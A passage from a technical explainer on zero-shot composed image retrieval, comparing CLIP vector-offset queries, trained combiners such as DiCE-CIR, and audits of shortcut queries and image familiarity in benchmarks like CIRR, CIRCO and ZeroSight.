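For a photo of a blue dress and "make it red", Δ is roughly T("a red dress") − T("a blue dress"), which is the kind of offset that SIMAT uses. It depends on the photo, so the argument about the two computers doesn't apply, and the text average cancels. Tursun and colleagues add Δ to the photo's vector, to the original caption's vector, or to a mixture of both. With the small CLIP, the scores were:

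| Query vector | FashionIQ, Recall@10 | CIRR, Recall@1 | CIRR, subset Recall@1 | CIRCO, mAP@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word (SEARLE) | 22.9 | 24.0 | 54.9 | 9.4 |
| Rewritten caption | 28.3 | 23.9 | 60.2 | 14.9 |
| Photo + 2Δ | 30.7 | 27.2 | 59.8 | 10.3 |
| Mixture | 34.8 | 33.3 | 65.8 | 19.9 |

Photo + 2Δ scores two to four times as high as the plain sum on FashionIQ, CIRR's Recall@1 and CIRCO. But much of that performance comes from rewriting the caption, because the rewritten caption does about as well without the photo's vector, and better on CIRCO. The photo does add something, as the mixture's scores show. For CIRCO, the mixture's weights work out to 0.25 for the photo, 0.75 for the original caption and 1.25 for Δ, so it is mostly a text query with some of the photo's appearance added.

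Na, Kim and Lee (2026), in *DiCE-CIR*, replaced addition with a small trained network. A language model took 1.22 million captioned images and wrote an instruction and a new caption for each. The network takes the photo's vector and the instruction's vector, joined end to end as x, and computes

query = W₃ (g(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x)

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices, g is a function that passes positive numbers and suppresses negative ones, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The product lets the instruction's effect depend on the photo, which a sum doesn't allow.

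Part of the training loss is an offset-alignment term, 1 minus the cosine between (query − photo) and (new caption − old caption). Another term pulls the query towards the new caption. The two terms conflict somewhat, because a query near a caption lies in the text region, so its difference from the photo includes the modality gap. Even so, removing the offset term lowered mAP@5 on CIRCO from 20.8 to 19.7.

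These are the scores with a larger CLIP model:

| Query vector | CIRCO, mAP@5 | CIRR, Recall@1 | CIRR, subset Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo alone | 2.5 | 7.2 | 20.4 |
| Instruction alone | 3.1 | 21.6 | 62.2 |
| Plain sum | 7.2 | 13.5 | 34.8 |
| SEARLE | 11.7 | 24.2 | 53.8 |
| DiCE-CIR | 20.8 | 28.2 | 61.4 |
| Mixture with Δ (Tursun and colleagues) | 25.7 | 36.2 | 68.1 |

DiCE-CIR scores nearly three times as high as the plain sum on CIRCO. It trains in about 12 minutes on two graphics cards and needs neither a captioning model nor a language model during a search, while the mixture needs both. But its subset score on CIRR is still slightly lower than that of the instruction alone.

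### Queries that need only one input

That result is reason to doubt the benchmark as much as the method. In 2021, Liu and colleagues had already found that retrieving with the instruction alone beat all the earlier methods they tested on subset recall. Baldrati and colleagues called this a major flaw in CIRR and traced it to how the sets were made. An automatic similarity measure chose the photos, so a set could contain both pillows and penguins. A worker writing an instruction to turn the pillow photo into the penguin photo can only describe the penguins, so the instruction can identify the target without the pillow photo.

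Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, measured the problem in CIRR, FashionIQ, CIRCO and LaSCo, a larger benchmark of everyday scenes. Like Linzen's versions of 3CosAdd without the offset, their test removes part of the question and checks whether the correct answer still comes back. They ran eleven recent embedding models on each query with both inputs, with the instruction and a black image, and with the photo and no instruction. If any model found a correct image in its top ten from one input alone, they counted the query as a shortcut.

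People then examined 4,741 of the remaining queries and kept those that made sense and had a specific answer. The last three rows show Recall@10 with both inputs for Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the strongest of the eleven models.

| | CIRR | FashionIQ | LaSCo | CIRCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved from one input (%) | 83.6 | 32.2 | 38.7 | 74.5 |
| Solved only from both (%) | 6.5 | 24.4 | 6.9 | 24.1 |
| Solved by no model (%) | 9.9 | 43.4 | 54.5 | 1.4 |
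| Valid, of those examined | 303 of 685 | 586 of 2,000 | 758 of 2,000 | 42 of 56 |
| Recall@10, all queries | 70.1 | 32.6 | 13.3 | 86.4 |
| Recall@10, shortcuts removed | 17.2 | 14.7 | 2.1 | 71.4 |
| Recall@10, valid queries only | 24.1 | 28.5 | 13.5 | 71.4 |

The 83.6% for CIRR is an upper estimate of the share of queries one system could solve from a single input, because it counts a query as solved if any of eleven models solved it from either the image or the text alone. The best single model solved 64.4% from one input. CIRCO's figure is high partly because a query counts as solved when any one of several correct images is in the top ten, and it comes from only 220 queries. A model that can solve a query from one input may also still use the other, for example to move the right image from eighth place to first.

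Of the queries that people examined, 64% were faulty, most often because many other images fitted equally well. After this second filter, the score returns nearly to its original level on FashionIQ and slightly exceeds it on LaSCo, so much of the drop on those two datasets came from bad queries. The drop on CIRR remains large. Attimonelli and colleagues also report that queries in the cleaned set can't be solved from one input alone, but that follows from how they selected the queries.

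The audit examines the benchmarks, and the eleven models it tests process the photo and instruction together instead of adding separate vectors. It therefore doesn't show how plain sums or DiCE-CIR would score on the cleaned queries.

### Photos that CLIP may have seen

"Zero-shot" usually means that the method was not trained on labelled sets of photo, instruction and target. In *Never Seen Before*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that it should also mean that the model has never seen the test images. CIRR and CIRCO use public photo collections, which may overlap with the web images used to train CLIP models. Baldrati and colleagues built CIRCO from the unlabelled part of COCO because researchers often train on the labelled part, but the unlabelled photos could still be in a web-scale training set.

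The new benchmark, ZeroSight, uses frames from videos published after March 31, 2022, when the most recent of the CLIP training sets they considered came out. It has 54,740 queries, and the reference and target frames come from the same video, so people and places stay the same. A language model wrote the instructions, and annotators reviewed them. Each query has about five correct images and eleven near misses. The table shows mAP@5 for the larger CLIP on both benchmarks, as Yang and colleagues report it:

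| Query vector | CIRCO | ZeroSight |
|---|---|---|
| Photo alone | 1.3 | 15.6 |
| Instruction alone | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Rewritten caption | 18.6 | 9.5 |
| SEARLE | 11.7 | 26.1 |

The ranking of the methods reverses on ZeroSight, because a caption discards the details that identify a particular person or room, and those details matter there. The photo alone even beats the rewritten caption, so ZeroSight also has a shortcut, but one that favors the photo. When Yang and colleagues gave less credit to correct images that rank below near misses, the score for the photo alone fell to 5.6 and SEARLE's only to 21.3.

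The conclusion that familiar images inflated the earlier scores doesn't follow from this comparison. SEARLE did better on the unseen frames than on CIRCO, and the two benchmarks also differ in how similar the reference and target are. Isolating the effect of familiarity would require seen and unseen images with the same kind of queries. The date limit also ensures that the frames are unseen only for models trained on older data.

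### When a score is evidence for addition

SEARLE, DiCE-CIR and the rewritten captions all combine the photo and instruction without adding their vectors, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the space supports arithmetic. Tursun and colleagues report a better test, on CIRCO with the small CLIP, that changes only the vector added to the photo's. Adding the instruction's own vector gave an mAP@5 of 2.7. Adding an offset gave 4.8 when SEARLE supplied it, 8.0 with a system that rewrites several captions, and 10.3 with the single rewritten caption. The offsets had weights of 1.5 to 2, compared with 1 for the instruction, which may explain part of the gain from 2.7 to 4.8, but the last two offsets had the same weight. How well addition works therefore depends heavily on the offset.

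The highest score for literal arithmetic comes from a contest with simple instructions such as "Remove motor and add Microwave". Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025), in *No Trust Issues Here*, trained a small language model to pick out the objects to add and remove, then computed

photo + T(added objects) − T(removed objects)

The nearest image Nafisi and colleagues retrieved was correct 95.4% of the time, against 88.6% for the team in second place. Reducing the instruction to named objects gives the arithmetic the concept vectors it needs. But Nafisi and colleagues also retrained the last layer of the image encoder so that the sum would land on the target, so their score shows that an embedding space can be trained to support such edits, not that the original space did.

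A high score is good evidence for additive structure when the encoders are unchanged, the photo alone and the instruction alone each score much lower, and the score drops sharply if the offset comes from another query. The last check would correspond to the shuffled pairs that Fournier and colleagues used for word offsets.
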